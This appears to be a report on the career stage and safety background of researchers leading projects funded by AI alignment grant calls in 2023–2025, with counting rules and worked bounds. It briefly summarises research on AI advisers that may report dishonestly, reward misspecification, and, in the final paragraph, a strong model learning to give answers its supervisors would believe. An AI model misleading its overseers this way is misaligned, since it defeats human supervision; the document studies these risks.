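# Who leads the projects funded by AI alignment grant calls, 2023–2025: career stage and background

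## What award lists show and how to count the people on them

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, without harmful side effects, and how to keep those systems under human control. Between 2023 and 2025, a philanthropy (Open Philanthropy), an AI company (OpenAI) and the governments of the United States, Britain and Canada invited researchers to apply for funding for work on alignment or on AI safety more broadly. Many of the winners' names are public, but their ranks and earlier work usually have to be found on a CV or a department's web page. Finding out whether the money went to tenured professors, people early in their careers or researchers outside universities therefore means looking up each winner, and a few choices about how to do this change the answer a good deal.

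AI alignment research spans several disciplines. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, expects progress to need cognitive scientists and information theorists as well as people who train models. Economists also contribute. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) models a person who takes advice from an AI system that reports honestly with a known probability and otherwise may send any message. The person's best policy is to believe reports within a certain range and treat more extreme ones as if they were at the nearest edge of it. If the question is true-or-false and the chance of honesty is below a half, the range shrinks to what the person already believed, and the advice is useless. The paper applies ordinary economic theory to a new problem, which helps show why being new to AI safety is very different from being new to research.

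### Calls, leads and careers

An open call is a public invitation to apply for money, with a deadline and published criteria. Many funders also approach researchers privately. The UK's Alignment Project is a fairly typical open call. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, it accepted short expressions of interest from 30 July to 10 September 2025. The institute then shortlisted teams and gave each a research sponsor, who helped turn the idea into a full proposal. A panel that excluded the sponsors judged the proposals. People who had never considered alignment before were welcome to apply, but the team's expertise and track record was one of the five criteria.

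The principal investigator, or lead, is the person responsible for a funded project. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) uses the term for anyone the applying institution designates who contributes substantively to developing or carrying out the research, so one project can have several. NSF corresponds with the first person listed on the form, but does not treat the order as a ranking of scientific standing. The money normally goes to a host organisation, usually the lead's university, which signs the agreement and pays the bills.

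Academic careers start with a doctorate, several years of supervised research. Many graduates then take a postdoctoral post, a temporary job under a senior researcher. The next step is to become an assistant professor, who runs a group, hires students and applies for grants, but can lose the job if the university decides against tenure, a permanent post. North American universities typically consider tenure after about six years, and it usually comes with promotion to associate professor. Northwestern University's *These Five Faculty Members Earned Promotions* lists four people who received both at once. A full professorship comes later and adds rank more than security. The CV of Alex Smolin, one of the two economists above, shows the early stages of this path, with a Yale doctorate in 2016, three years as a research fellow in Bonn and an assistant professorship at the Toulouse School of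 Economics since 2019 (Smolin, 2025).

Funders have reason to care which of these people leads a project. A professor brings a laboratory, students and colleagues, but can often spend only part of the week on the project, and much of the grant may pay other people's salaries. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) allowed applicants to budget for doctoral students and postdocs, and stated no preference between paying for them and paying for the lead's time. Three principal investigators at a German research institute won a two-year grant that will support five researchers full time, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026). A student or an independent researcher has no laboratory but can work on the problem full time. The better choice presumably depends on whether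 the work needs many people or one person's sustained attention, which can't be determined from an award list.

### The counting rules

Six categories cover the leads.

| Career stage | Who belongs in it |
|---|---|
| Tenured faculty | Academics in a permanent post: usually associate or full professors in North America, and permanent equivalents elsewhere |
| Junior faculty | Assistant professors and equivalents who run a group but have no permanent post yet |
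| Postdoc | Researchers with a doctorate in a fixed-term post under someone else's direction |
| Student | People enrolled for a degree, usually a doctorate |
| Independent researcher | People who lead a project without employment at a university, company or research organisation |
| Organisation staff | Employees of a non-profit, company or research institute outside the faculty system |

Career stage means a person's stage on the date of the award agreement, or on the date of the announcement if the agreement date is not public. The choice of date can matter because some people are promoted between applying and receiving the award. Northwestern's promotions took effect on 1 September, a common date in American universities, so if a call closes in spring and pays out in autumn, a few people who applied as assistant professors will have tenure by the time of the award.

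A job title doesn't always show whether someone has tenure. A handful of American universities, including MIT, appoint associate professors without tenure. British lecturers generally get an open-ended contract after probation, but web pages don't record when probation ends, so they have to be classified by rank, with lecturers counted as junior faculty and senior lecturers as tenured. The French version of *Alex Smolin*, a page on the site of his employer, the Toulouse School of Economics, gives his current position as assistant professor, but a few lines earlier it has "Professeur d'Economie" under his name, which a hurried reader would take to mean that he is tenured.

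People who fit two categories are counted by their post at the host organisation. For example, Yoshua Bengio is a full professor in Montreal and the founder of the non-profit LawZero, which holds one of the UK awards. If he led that award, he would count as organisation staff. Group leaders at research institutes without professorial ranks also count as organisation staff, even when their job is much like an assistant professor's. That choice is debatable, and counting them as junior faculty instead would move three people on the Tübingen grant alone. An independent researcher who finds a host only so that it can receive the money still counts as independent.

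Leads are sorted into three levels of safety background as of the day the call opened, to show whether the money drew them into the field. A lead is new to safety if they had no paper, grant or post concerned with AI safety before that day. A lead is adjacent if their earlier work was on robustness, interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), verification or preference learning, and they did not present it as safety research. A lead is established if they had at least one earlier paper, grant or post on safety. This is a low bar, and it puts someone with a single workshop paper in the same group as someone who has worked only on safety for ten years. Any count of new leads is more likely too high than too low, because a paper that the search missed can only move a person out of that group.

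Finally, each call gets two counts, one of first-named leads only and one of all named leads. Counting only first names gives every project equal weight, but it depends on name order, which may mean very little. The three Tübingen investigators, Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping, appear in alphabetical order, and the announcement doesn't list any of them as in charge of the other two. Counting all named leads avoids this problem, but it gives a project with five professors five times the weight of a project with one student.

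### Three awards from the UK Alignment Project

Name order is weak evidence about who leads a project. The Toulouse School of Economics' *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) lists Smolin, an assistant professor, before his partner Piotr Dworczak, an associate professor at Northwestern. The award goes to junior faculty if only the first name is counted, but is half junior and half tenured if both are. The school had an obvious reason to put its own professor first. Smolin and Dworczak's paper about misaligned advisers lists Dworczak first, with a circled "r" between the names, which economists use to show that the order was drawn at random.

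Smolin's safety background is harder to classify than his rank. His publications before the call are on the design of information and prices, including the pricing of large language models, and none is about safety. But since 2024 he has been co-investigator on a project called "Trust and Responsibility in Artificial Intelligence", worth about €230,000 to each investigator. That title could cover many subjects, and a title alone shouldn't be enough to make someone established, so Smolin counts as new, with a flag for a borderline case. Dworczak and Smolin released their paper in February 2026, well after the call opened, but they did part of the analysis while Smolin was visiting Northwestern and Columbia, and his CV dates those visits to the autumn of 2024 and the spring of 2025. He was therefore already working on misalignment before the UK call opened. The rule relies on the public record,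 so it will count some people as new who had already started working on safety privately.

A second award, "(Mis)aligned Preferences", went to three Stanford professors to study what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences. *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, from Stanford's department of management science and engineering, lists the department's Ben Van Roy and Ramesh Johari before John Duchi in the photograph caption, but its text identifies Duchi, an associate professor of statistics and electrical engineering, as the leader. All three have tenure, so counting everyone rather than only the leader changes the number of people from one to three but doesn't change the career stage.

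It does change the safety background. Duchi counts as adjacent because he has published on making learned models robust to adversarial inputs. Van Roy counts as established because of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), which appeared online on 15 July 2025, about two weeks before the call opened on 30 July. The paper showed that if a reward function gives even slight credit to things people want only as a means, a system that maximises the reward can end up with the worst available outcome. If the call had opened at the start of July, Van Roy would have counted as adjacent because of his earlier work on learning rewards from human choices. Any cut-off date produces cases like this, and it is more sensible to report them than to move the date.

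Van Roy also has his own award, for a mathematical model of how training produces a dangerous system. The two Stanford awards have four lead positions, held by three people. Shares by career stage are based on positions, so Van Roy counts twice. This report also gives the number of people wherever it differs from the number of positions.

The remaining example is Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, also tenured at Stanford. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes their plan to test an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training, whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. Silverstein, a theoretical physicist, developed the method with G. Bruno De Luca. She is new to the field unless an earlier safety paper turns up, but Ganguli appears in Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep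 Learning Systems*, a list of grants from 2022. Counting only the first person listed on each project would therefore record a physicist entering the field and miss that she joined someone who had held alignment funding for more than three years.

| Award | Stage, first-named lead | Stage, all named leads | Background, first-named lead | Established in safety, all named leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
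| Designing Human-AI Interactions | Junior | 1 junior, 1 tenured | New (borderline) | None known |
| (Mis)aligned Preferences | Tenured | 3 tenured | Adjacent | Van Roy |
| Precision optimisation and symmetry breaking | Tenured | 2 tenured | New | Ganguli |
| Together | 1 of 3 junior | 1 of 7 junior | None established | At least 2 of 7 |

Junior faculty make up a third of the people if only the first person listed on each award is counted, and a seventh if the full teams are. Perhaps more interestingly, none of the three people listed first is an established safety researcher, but two of the three full teams include one. These awards were hand-picked, so the results can't be generalized to the other 57. They do show that the choice of counting rule can support either the claim that a call reached outsiders or the claim that it funded the usual people.

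### Complete lists and partial samples

A complete list is a public record that names the lead of every award in a round. With a complete list, the only remaining errors are in how the leads are classified, and further research on them will reduce those errors. Some lists only appear complete. Good Ventures, the foundation behind the 2022 grants, introduces its names with "Recipients include", so its list may leave some out. An earlier version from Open Philanthropy, which recommended the grants, had a lower total and one fewer name under interpretability.

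Where no complete list exists, names have to come from announcements, personal pages and the acknowledgements in papers. This sample is not random, because universities and institutes with press offices announce their own researchers' awards, while an independent researcher, whose host may only handle the money, has no press office to do so. For example, four Canadians received UK Alignment Project funding, and Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, publicised only the two who were its own researchers. Someone who found only that page would miss the other two, including Yonatan Kahn of the University of Toronto, whom CIFAR (2026), the Canadian research organisation that shared the cost, names on its own list. Announcements therefore probably overstate the share of faculty, especially those at large, well-known institutions, but by an unknown amount.

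The other ways of finding winners also miss people. The March 2026 version of Dworczak and Smolin's paper acknowledges two French funders but not the Alignment Project, although Toulouse had announced the award a month earlier, so a search of acknowledgements would have missed it. Checking the colleagues of known winners finds more winners, but they resemble the ones already known. Smolin's doctoral supervisor at Yale, Dirk Bergemann, holds another of the 60 awards, and a search that began with either economist would soon reach the other but would not help find the physicists.

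The safest way to handle a sample like this is to calculate how much the missing people could change the result. In an invented example, a call has 50 leads, a search identifies 15 of them, and 9 of those 15 (60%) are junior faculty. If none of the 35 missing leads is junior faculty, the true share is 9 out of 50, or 18%. If all of them are, it is 9 + 35 = 44 out of 50, or 88%. These are worst-case bounds, and no narrower range is justified without some assumption about the missing people. In general, if there are N leads, n of them are identified, and k of those n are in the category, the share lies between k/N and (k + N − n)/N.

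The gap between the bounds is (N − n)/N, the proportion of leads still unidentified, whatever the identified ones turn out to be. Here it is 70 percentage points, and narrowing it to 10 would require identifying 45 of the 50 leads. A random sample of 15 would put the share at roughly 40% to 80%, but it would be a mistake to quote that range for people found in press releases, who are not a random sample. In the invented call, the wide bounds still rule out the claim that hardly any junior faculty won, but leave open whether they were a majority.

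The formula also needs N. For first-named leads, N is the number of awards, which funders often publish. For all named leads, N is the total size of the teams. Unless a record lists every team in full, N is unknown and the bounds can't be calculated.

### Winners and applicants

Even a complete and perfectly classified list covers only the people who won. It can't show whether a funder favoured one career stage over another, because that depends on how many people at each stage applied.

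The US National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, publish figures for both applicants and winners. Among new applications for their standard project grants in fiscal year 2025, NIH (2026) counts 2,505 established investigators and 1,144 early-stage ones as winners, a ratio of more than two to one. But 12,770 established investigators and 6,065 early-stage ones had applied, so their success rates were nearly the same, at 19.6% and 18.9%. The group that did worst, investigators who were past the early-stage window and had never held a major NIH grant, would be easy to overlook in a list of winners. Of the 7,639 who applied, 761 won, a rate of 10.0%.

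Comparisons over time have the same weakness. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of early-stage winners fell by 28%, but the success rate of early-stage applicants fell by 37% because more of them were applying for fewer grants.

The institute could make an equivalent table for the UK Alignment Project. The application form required each contact person's role and invited a link to a career profile, so the institute has much of the information it would need for all 800 or more applications, but its announcement gives only totals.

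Before any selection, entry rules limit who can lead an application. The UK call required the lead applicant to be employed by the host organisation for the length of the grant. The UK AI Security Institute took this to exclude most doctoral students from leading, though they could be collaborators, and told shortlisted teams led by a student to name an employed colleague as lead instead. A student may therefore have written a winning proposal but be listed under a supervisor's name, or not be listed at all. In countries such as the Netherlands, where universities commonly employ their doctoral candidates, the same student could have led the project.

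## The US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems, 2023–24

Professors of some rank must have led practically all 11 projects in the first round of the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, a partnership between NSF, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Non-profit research organisations could apply, but all 11 projects went to universities, and American universities could apply only on behalf of their faculty members. These facts don't establish how many of the professors had tenure or how many were new to AI safety.

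### What the programme asked for

NSF published the call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, on 27 February 2023, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. A learning-enabled system is one with a machine-learning component, such as a self-driving car that recognises pedestrians with a neural network. Applicants had to define what safety meant for their whole system, state the conditions under which it would hold, and explain how they would check it by proof or experiment.

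Some of the programme's topics were close to alignment. NSF's examples of undesirable behaviour included "competently achieving unintended objectives", and it invited methods for inspecting the internal logic of trained models. It excluded defences against adversaries, as well as projects that would make systems safer mainly by making them more accurate.

The programme's requirements probably suited engineers better than alignment researchers. A drone engineer can define safety as avoiding collisions and then try to prove that the controller guarantees it, but researchers who worry that a language model might pursue the wrong goal have no agreed definition of safety. The larger grants also required an experiment on an actual system, and NSF returned proposals without review if they didn't include a plan for one.

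The smaller grants, called Foundation projects, paid up to $800,000 over at most three years. Synergy projects paid up to $1.5 million over at most four years. NSF expected to make about nine awards in each of two years and to spend $20 million in total. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme, a quarter of the planned spending.

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures helped pay for the programme, but NSF chose which projects to fund. NSF usually sends a proposal to three to ten outside experts in its field. A programme officer weighs their advice and makes a recommendation to a division director. The two philanthropies could observe this process and read unattributed reviews. Reviewers considered how well qualified each team was, but earlier work on AI safety was not among the criteria. If experts in control theory (the mathematics of steering machines) reviewed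 the proposals from control theorists, a strong record in control theory presumably counted for more than familiarity with alignment.

NSF also let each investigator join only one proposal per deadline, so nobody could lead one project and share another in the same round, as Van Roy did in the UK.

### Counting the projects

NSF announced 11 first-round projects worth $10.9 million, an average of just under $1 million each. Both the number of projects and the total funding were slightly higher than planned. The announcement lists every project's title and universities, with a short summary, but does not name the project leads.

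NSF selected investigators in two rounds, in 2023 and 2024, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a meeting that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania. University pages, a CV and CPS-VO (a website for researchers who work on software-controlled physical systems, such as cars and power grids) identify four second-round awards, which went to Purdue, Georgia Tech, Utah and New Hampshire.

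The New Hampshire award, for robots that help older people live at home, is worth $1,499,417, just under the $1.5 million maximum. Utah's is worth $439,425, and Georgia Tech's is worth $400,000. These three total about $2.3 million, less than a quarter of the $10 million planned for the year, so the four awards are probably well short of the full round. The count below is a partial sample based on the other records. A complete count would start with the awards database linked from the NSF's programme page, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*.

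Counting award numbers would overstate the number of projects. When several universities apply together, each can submit part of the proposal and receive its own award, with a separate number, budget and principal investigator. For example, in his slides *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, Weiming Xiang (2025) of Augusta University gives his grant number as 2331938 and names Hoang-Dung Tran, who held number 2331937 at Nebraska, as the lead. Counting both awards would turn one project into two and make Xiang the lead of the second. FindGrants, a commercial grant-search site, lists the same abstract under a third number, 2612141, perhaps because one of the investigators changed universities.

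The 11 first-round projects have 18 university places between them, so mistakenly counting a lead for each place could add as many as seven extra leads. It would also favour large teams and, in at least one case, count both a senior researcher and her former postdoc. Naira Hovakimyan of Illinois leads a project with a partner at South Carolina who held that post in her lab, as Tucker reports in the university's announcement.

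Linked awards also make the sums confusing. Arizona State University's *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Systems* is listed at $750,000 for a four-year project with Michigan and Ohio State. This is probably Arizona State's share, not the total, because only Synergy projects could start with a four-year term, and they all cost more than $800,000.

### The leads

Six leads have names attached to them in these records.

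| Lead | University and round | Rank at award | Field | Safety background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naira Hovakimyan | Illinois, first | Tenured | Control of autonomous systems | Unclassified, probably adjacent |
| Nikolai Matni | Pennsylvania, first | Unclassified | Control and robotics | Unclassified, probably adjacent |
| Hoang-Dung Tran | Nebraska, first | Unclassified | Formal verification | Unclassified, probably adjacent |
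| Tianyi Zhang | Purdue, second | Junior | Software engineering | Adjacent (borderline) |
| Kyriakos Vamvoudakis | Georgia Tech, second | Tenured | Control theory | Adjacent |
| Daniel Brown | Utah, second | Junior | Robot learning from human feedback | Established |

The leads of two second-round awards are uncertain. CPS-VO's page for the Purdue award has Zhang as the lead, but its list of posters from a researchers' meeting has Bo Han of George Mason University in the lead's column, with the same award number. Zhang is the more likely lead, since he also attended the 2025 workshop for award holders and Han did not. The poster list may show who brought the poster. Vamvoudakis's award has "Collaborative Research" in its title, so he has a partner at another university who could be the overall lead.

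The table has no row for the University of New Hampshire's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place*. The project lists Sajay Arthanat as an investigator, but the university's only participant at the 2025 workshop was Momotaz Begum, so either might lead it. The lead of Penn's larger project is also unclear, since Penn's robotics lab, the GRASP Laboratory, names Dinesh Jayaraman and three others as co-principal investigators.

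The workshop's participant list can't reliably fill the remaining gaps because it mixes award holders with guests. It includes two people from Wisconsin and four from Princeton, although each university had one project.

Of the 15 known project leads, two are tenured, two are junior faculty and 11 are unclassified. By safety background, one is established, two are adjacent and 12 are unclassified, with none confirmed as new. In the first round, only one of the 11 leads is confirmed as tenured, so the tenured share could be anywhere from 9% to 100%. These records therefore don't show whether NSF's money went mainly to senior or junior professors, though the entry rules support the claim that it went to professors.

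### Are control theorists new to safety?

Five of the six identified leads work in control, formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets a specification) or robotics. The sixth, Zhang, is a software engineer whose project tests self-driving cars in near-collisions. Six people are too few to generalise from, but the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* says that most of the programme's investigators have backgrounds in control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods. Of the 11 first-round summaries, eight are about robots, vehicles, power systems, other autonomous systems or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Two are about generative AI, and one is about detecting data unlike anything in a model's training set.

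Verification is on the list of adjacent subjects, so people like Tran are easy to place once someone has checked their earlier papers. Control theorists are harder to place, because they have used the word "safety" for decades, usually to mean that a machine that starts within a set of acceptable states never leaves it. For a drone, that set might be every position in which it doesn't touch the ceiling.

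This report counts work on proving that a machine respects limits an engineer has already written down as adjacent, because much of alignment concerns what happens when nobody can write down the right limits or goals. Someone could reasonably argue that such a proof is AI safety research when the machine is a drone with a neural network on board. Vamvoudakis, whose biography lists "safe/assured autonomy" among his specialities, would then count as established, and so would a large part of the programme. A control theorist or roboticist with no earlier work on any of the adjacent subjects would count as new.

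Brown is an exception among the roboticists because he was already an established safety researcher when he received the NSF award. His 2020 doctoral thesis was on safe ways to infer from demonstrations what a person wants. According to his CV, he taught a course on human-AI alignment in autumn 2022, before the call opened, and held a $140,000 Open Philanthropy grant for work on value alignment in 2023–24.

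### New work or new labels?

The programme may have drawn capable engineers into AI safety, or it may have paid them to describe existing work in new terms. There is decent evidence for the second. NSF award numbers begin with the two-digit year of the proposal, and the CPS-VO poster list shows that several participants already had NSF awards on similar subjects. Xiang had one beginning in 21 for trustworthy upgrades to cyber-physical systems that rely on machine learning. Vamvoudakis had one beginning in 22 on adversarial learning in systems that combine people and machines. Mario Sznaier of Northeastern University, who is not among the known winners, had one beginning in 20 called "Safe Learning-Enabled Cyberphysical Systems", so NSF was funding work under almost the same name about three years before the programme existed.

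The abstract of Vamvoudakis's award takes a sentence from NSF's call and changes one word. The sentence explains why traditional systems, which are "evaluated pointwise with respect to a fixed test set", give little assurance in unfamiliar conditions. The abstract, in CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, also proposes tools from control theory, multi-agent autonomy and formal methods, which overlap heavily with the expertise in his biography. Applicants often echo the language of a call, so the borrowed sentence doesn't show that the research was old, but it does mean that the safety language in an abstract is poor evidence of a change in direction.

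The Nebraska and Augusta abstract is more specific. The team plans a new formal language for stating safety requirements, which can produce both a yes-or-no verdict and a numerical measure of how safe a system is. It will build tools to check neural networks against those requirements and try them on small self-driving cars. This is new research and fits the call well. It is also a natural next step for researchers who already verified cyber-physical systems, and it would have fitted NSF's existing programme on those systems.

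The case for widening is strongest for the projects on generative AI. Researchers at Harvard proposed theoretical guarantees that systems like ChatGPT will behave as intended, with checks and fail-safes for both the near and long term. A team from UCLA and Illinois proposed algorithms to verify and enforce constraints on what a model generates, partly to align it with human values. Neither project would have been a natural fit for NSF's programme for cyber-physical systems. But without knowing who led the projects and what those people had done before, we can't tell whether the money brought anyone new into the field or supported people already there.

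One of NSF's stated aims was to build a shared community, and Alur's workshop contributed to this by bringing the award holders together with specialists in language models and learning theory. But the organisers invited those specialists because they thought the award holders came from too narrow a range of backgrounds.

Most of the control and verification awards seem better described as relabelling, although the word makes them sound worse than they are. NSF wanted reliable guarantees for self-driving cars and power grids, so it was sensible to fund the people who knew most about guarantees. Open Philanthropy, however, filed its grant under potential risks from advanced AI. The programme's value for reducing those risks depends on whether methods for proving things about small, well-specified systems will ever work on large models whose goals nobody can fully specify. The workshop's participants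 acknowledged that formal verification has serious trouble scaling and often can't handle properties that depend on meaning.

### After the second round

The call covered only the 2023 and 2024 fiscal years. NSF has since archived the call and the programme page, which lists no later deadline or successor programme. The 2025 workshop report argued that safety is a good use of public research money and should get more of it, because companies find it hard to make money from safety and so give it a lower priority. The report also proposed a broader group of researchers than the programme had funded, with specialists in human-AI interaction, learning theory and large models alongside those in formal methods.

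Many of the projects are still under way. The Purdue and Georgia Tech awards, and Arizona State's first-round award, run until 30 September 2027.

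## OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, 2024

NSF's rules made it hard for students or independent researchers to lead a project. OpenAI invited both groups to apply for its Superalignment Fast Grants, and in spring 2024 it funded 50 of 2,700 applicants. It doesn't appear to have published their names. Announcements by two universities identify the leads of two awards, both assistant professors. The career stages and backgrounds of the other 48 leads are unknown.

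### What OpenAI offered

In December 2023, OpenAI partnered with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, to offer $10 million in grants for research on "superalignment", OpenAI's term for the alignment of AI systems much smarter than people. The announcement, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, offered $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, non-profits and individual researchers. Graduate students could apply for a one-year Superalignment Fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs.

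The standard way to align a chatbot is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. OpenAI expected this to stop working once models produced things people couldn't judge, such as a million lines of complicated code. OpenAI was particularly interested in interpretability, in using AI to help people check other AI systems, and in weak-to-strong generalization (whether a strong model can learn well from a weaker supervisor). It also welcomed work on adversarial robustness, which NSF had excluded.

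Applicants didn't need experience in alignment, and OpenAI said it was actively looking for people who wanted to try it for the first time. On the application page, OpenAI described the control of much smarter systems as "a solvable machine learning problem". OpenAI was thus inviting ordinary machine-learning researchers to apply, much as NSF had invited control theorists by insisting on precise definitions of safety. Research experience presumably still mattered. In its answers to applicants' questions, OpenAI advised them to describe their background crisply, along with what they planned to do and why it mattered for alignment.

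OpenAI also hoped to pay the fellows' computing money to them directly, so that they could decide how to use it. Universities often keep part of a grant for overheads, and a student may need a supervisor's approval to spend the rest. At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour, $75,000 would rent three high-end AI chips around the clock for a year, with some money left over. That is enough for many experiments on small models but far too little to train a leading one. Students who needed more could apply for an ordinary grant.

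This arrangement makes it much clearer who leads a project, because a Superalignment fellow, unlike most students on UK applications, would be the lead both formally and in practice. It also makes the fellows hard to find, because a university that doesn't receive the money has no grant to announce.

The grants were called "fast" because OpenAI promised decisions within four weeks of the 18 February 2024 deadline. Its reviewers would have had to read nearly 100 applications a day to get through all 2,700 in that time. A short form helps newcomers because applying takes little time, but a reviewer with only a few minutes for each application may well rely on a familiar name or university. It's hard to say which effect was larger without knowing who applied.

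### An acceptance rate of 1.9%

The figures for applicants and winners come from *Research Highlight*, a profile of one recipient published by his employer, a small academic computer science institute called the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC). Fifty winners out of 2,700 applicants is a success rate of 1.9%, about a tenth of the rate for early-stage investigators at NIH.

The two rates aren't really comparable, although competition was clearly fierce. An application to OpenAI took much less work than a proposal for a medical research grant, so more people with a slim chance probably applied. OpenAI also let the same person take part in several applications, so the 2,700 "applicants" may be applications rather than people. Similarly, the 50 "winners" may be awards rather than people, since two professors shared the award in the TTIC profile. This report counts them as awards.

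If OpenAI spent the whole $10 million, the 50 awards averaged $200,000, close to the bottom of the advertised range. A single award of $2 million would have left the other 49 with an average of about $163,000. Most winners therefore probably received enough to fund one or two people's work, but not to set up a laboratory.

### Half the money, by host organisation

The closest thing to an official list of recipients is the tax records of OpenAI's non-profit parent, which must report the organisations it gives grants to. Kindora, a site for charities looking for funders, reproduces the entries on its page *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*. Fourteen of them are for a "Superalignment Research Grant".

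| Host organisation | Amount |
|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | $950,000 |
| University of California, Berkeley | $950,000 |
| Stanford University | $524,000 |
| Harvard University | $518,000 |
| Princeton University | $420,000 |
| EleutherAI | $250,000 |
| TTIC | $230,000 |
| University of Virginia | $200,000 |
| University of Texas at Austin | $180,000 |
| University of Michigan | $170,000 and $102,000 |
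| Cornell University | $150,000 |
| University of Pennsylvania | $150,000 |
| Washington University in St. Louis | $133,000 |
| Total | $4,927,000 |

Kindora's date of 2025 for these grants is almost certainly wrong. All the grants it lists for 2025, including those for other purposes, add up to $7,610,333, which is exactly the total for 2024 in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*.

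The 14 entries cover 49% of the $10 million. A commenter on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote, without giving a source, that at least half of the money came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organisation. The tax records fit the claim well, but they would also fit if OpenAI's commercial arm paid some of the grants, or if some of the money was paid after 2024.

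Universities and TTIC received 95% of the money in the table, but the table leaves out direct grants to individuals and grants to foreign organisations, so it may make the programme look more conventionally academic than it was. On its tax return, OpenAI answered "No" when asked whether it had given more than $5,000 to individuals in the United States, to individuals abroad or to foreign organisations. Any money that went directly to students or independent researchers, or to universities outside the United States, therefore came from somewhere else. The missing half could have gone largely to these recipients or to more American professors.

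The entries also don't list how many awards each host received. The smallest grant on offer was $100,000, so Carnegie Mellon's $950,000 could be one large award or as many as nine small ones. By the same arithmetic, the 14 entries could cover up to 44 full awards, but they could also cover fewer than 14, because two universities that shared an award might each have an entry for it.

A university's name doesn't show the lead's career stage either. Cornell and Pennsylvania each received $150,000, the same amount as a student fellowship. OpenAI only "generally" hoped to pay the computing money directly, so it may have sent some fellowships through universities. But $150,000 is also a plausible size for a professor's small grant, so the amount alone isn't enough to count either grant as a student award.

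EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that builds open language models, is the only host in the table outside academia. Its project lead was probably a staff member, but could have been an independent researcher who needed an organisation to receive the money. Either way, at least one award went to someone who was not university faculty.

### The people behind the awards

Four people have some public connection to the grants.

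| Person | Host | Stage at award | Safety background | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhiyuan Li | TTIC | Junior | New | Employer's profile |
| Sanjeev Arora, with Li | Princeton | Tenured | Adjacent (borderline) | Profile of Li |
| Chien-Ju Ho | Washington University | Junior | Unclassified | Press release and matching amount |
| Rylan Schaeffer | Stanford | Student | Unclassified | Initials in an acknowledgement, may not be a lead |

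Tax records help identify Ho's award as a Superalignment grant. WashU's *OpenAI awards grant to improve machine learning models* gives his rank and the amount, $133,000, but not the name of the scheme. The university's Superalignment entry in the tax records is for the same amount, and the subject also fits, since Ho is studying when weak human supervision can improve a strong model. He compares this to chess, where a modest player may learn more from someone slightly better than from a world champion, whose games rarely reach the positions the modest player will face.

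Schaeffer's case is much less certain. In the acknowledgements of *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), an author identified as RS thanks Stanford Data Science and "an OpenAI Superalignment grant". RS is almost certainly Schaeffer. One page from his laboratory, Stanford Trustworthy AI Research (STAIR), lists him as about to start the third year of his doctorate, and another lists him as a fourth-year student, so he was very probably a student when OpenAI made its awards. But he may not have led a project. Doctoral students often thank a grant that their supervisor holds, and Stanford's $524,000 would have been enough to support several people. He also wrote "grant", whereas a fellow would more naturally have written "fellowship".

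Leaving Schaeffer out, the sample has two first-named leads, Li and Ho, both junior faculty. With 50 awards, the worst-case bounds on the junior share are 4% and 98%. The upper bound is below 100% because the EleutherAI award can't belong to junior faculty. The tenured and student shares could each be anywhere from 0% to 94%. If Schaeffer did lead an award, the student share would be at least 2% and the tenured share at most 92%.

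The named leads are two junior faculty and one tenured professor. Each group's share of all leads can't be bounded, because the total number of people on the 50 teams is unknown. Of the two known first-named leads, one was new to safety and the other is unclassified, so the share of first-named leads across the 50 teams who were new to safety could be anything from 2% to 100%.

These ranges are nearly useless, and it would be a mistake to narrow them by treating two assistant professors as typical, because universities like to publicise a new professor's first grants but may not announce a famous professor's fifteenth. The sample includes no confirmed Superalignment fellow or independent winner, although OpenAI designed much of the programme for these groups.

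### Li, Arora and learning from a weaker teacher

Li and Arora won their award in April 2024 to study weak-to-strong generalization. OpenAI researchers had recently run the basic experiment. They trained a small model on a task using correct answers and had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. They then trained a much larger model on those labels and tested it against the correct answers. The small model stands in for a human supervisor and the large one for a superhuman AI.

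If the large model simply copied its teacher, it would copy the mistakes and do no better. But when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, a far more capable model, on language tasks, the result was usually better than the teacher. OpenAI measured the improvement as a share of what was possible:

share of the gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the large model's score when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the student gets 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 15 of a possible 30 percentage points, or half the gap. A full recovery would mean that the teacher's mistakes had not lowered the student's score.

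One explanation is that the large model can already do the task from its earlier training, and the labels only have to show which task is intended. Another is that the correct rule is simpler than the supervisor's mistakes, so the large model learns it first. Both give some hope for supervising superhuman systems, but neither guarantees that it will work. People make systematic mistakes, and a model trained on a great deal of human writing may easily predict them. It could then learn to give the answers its supervisors would believe, even when it could answer correctly.

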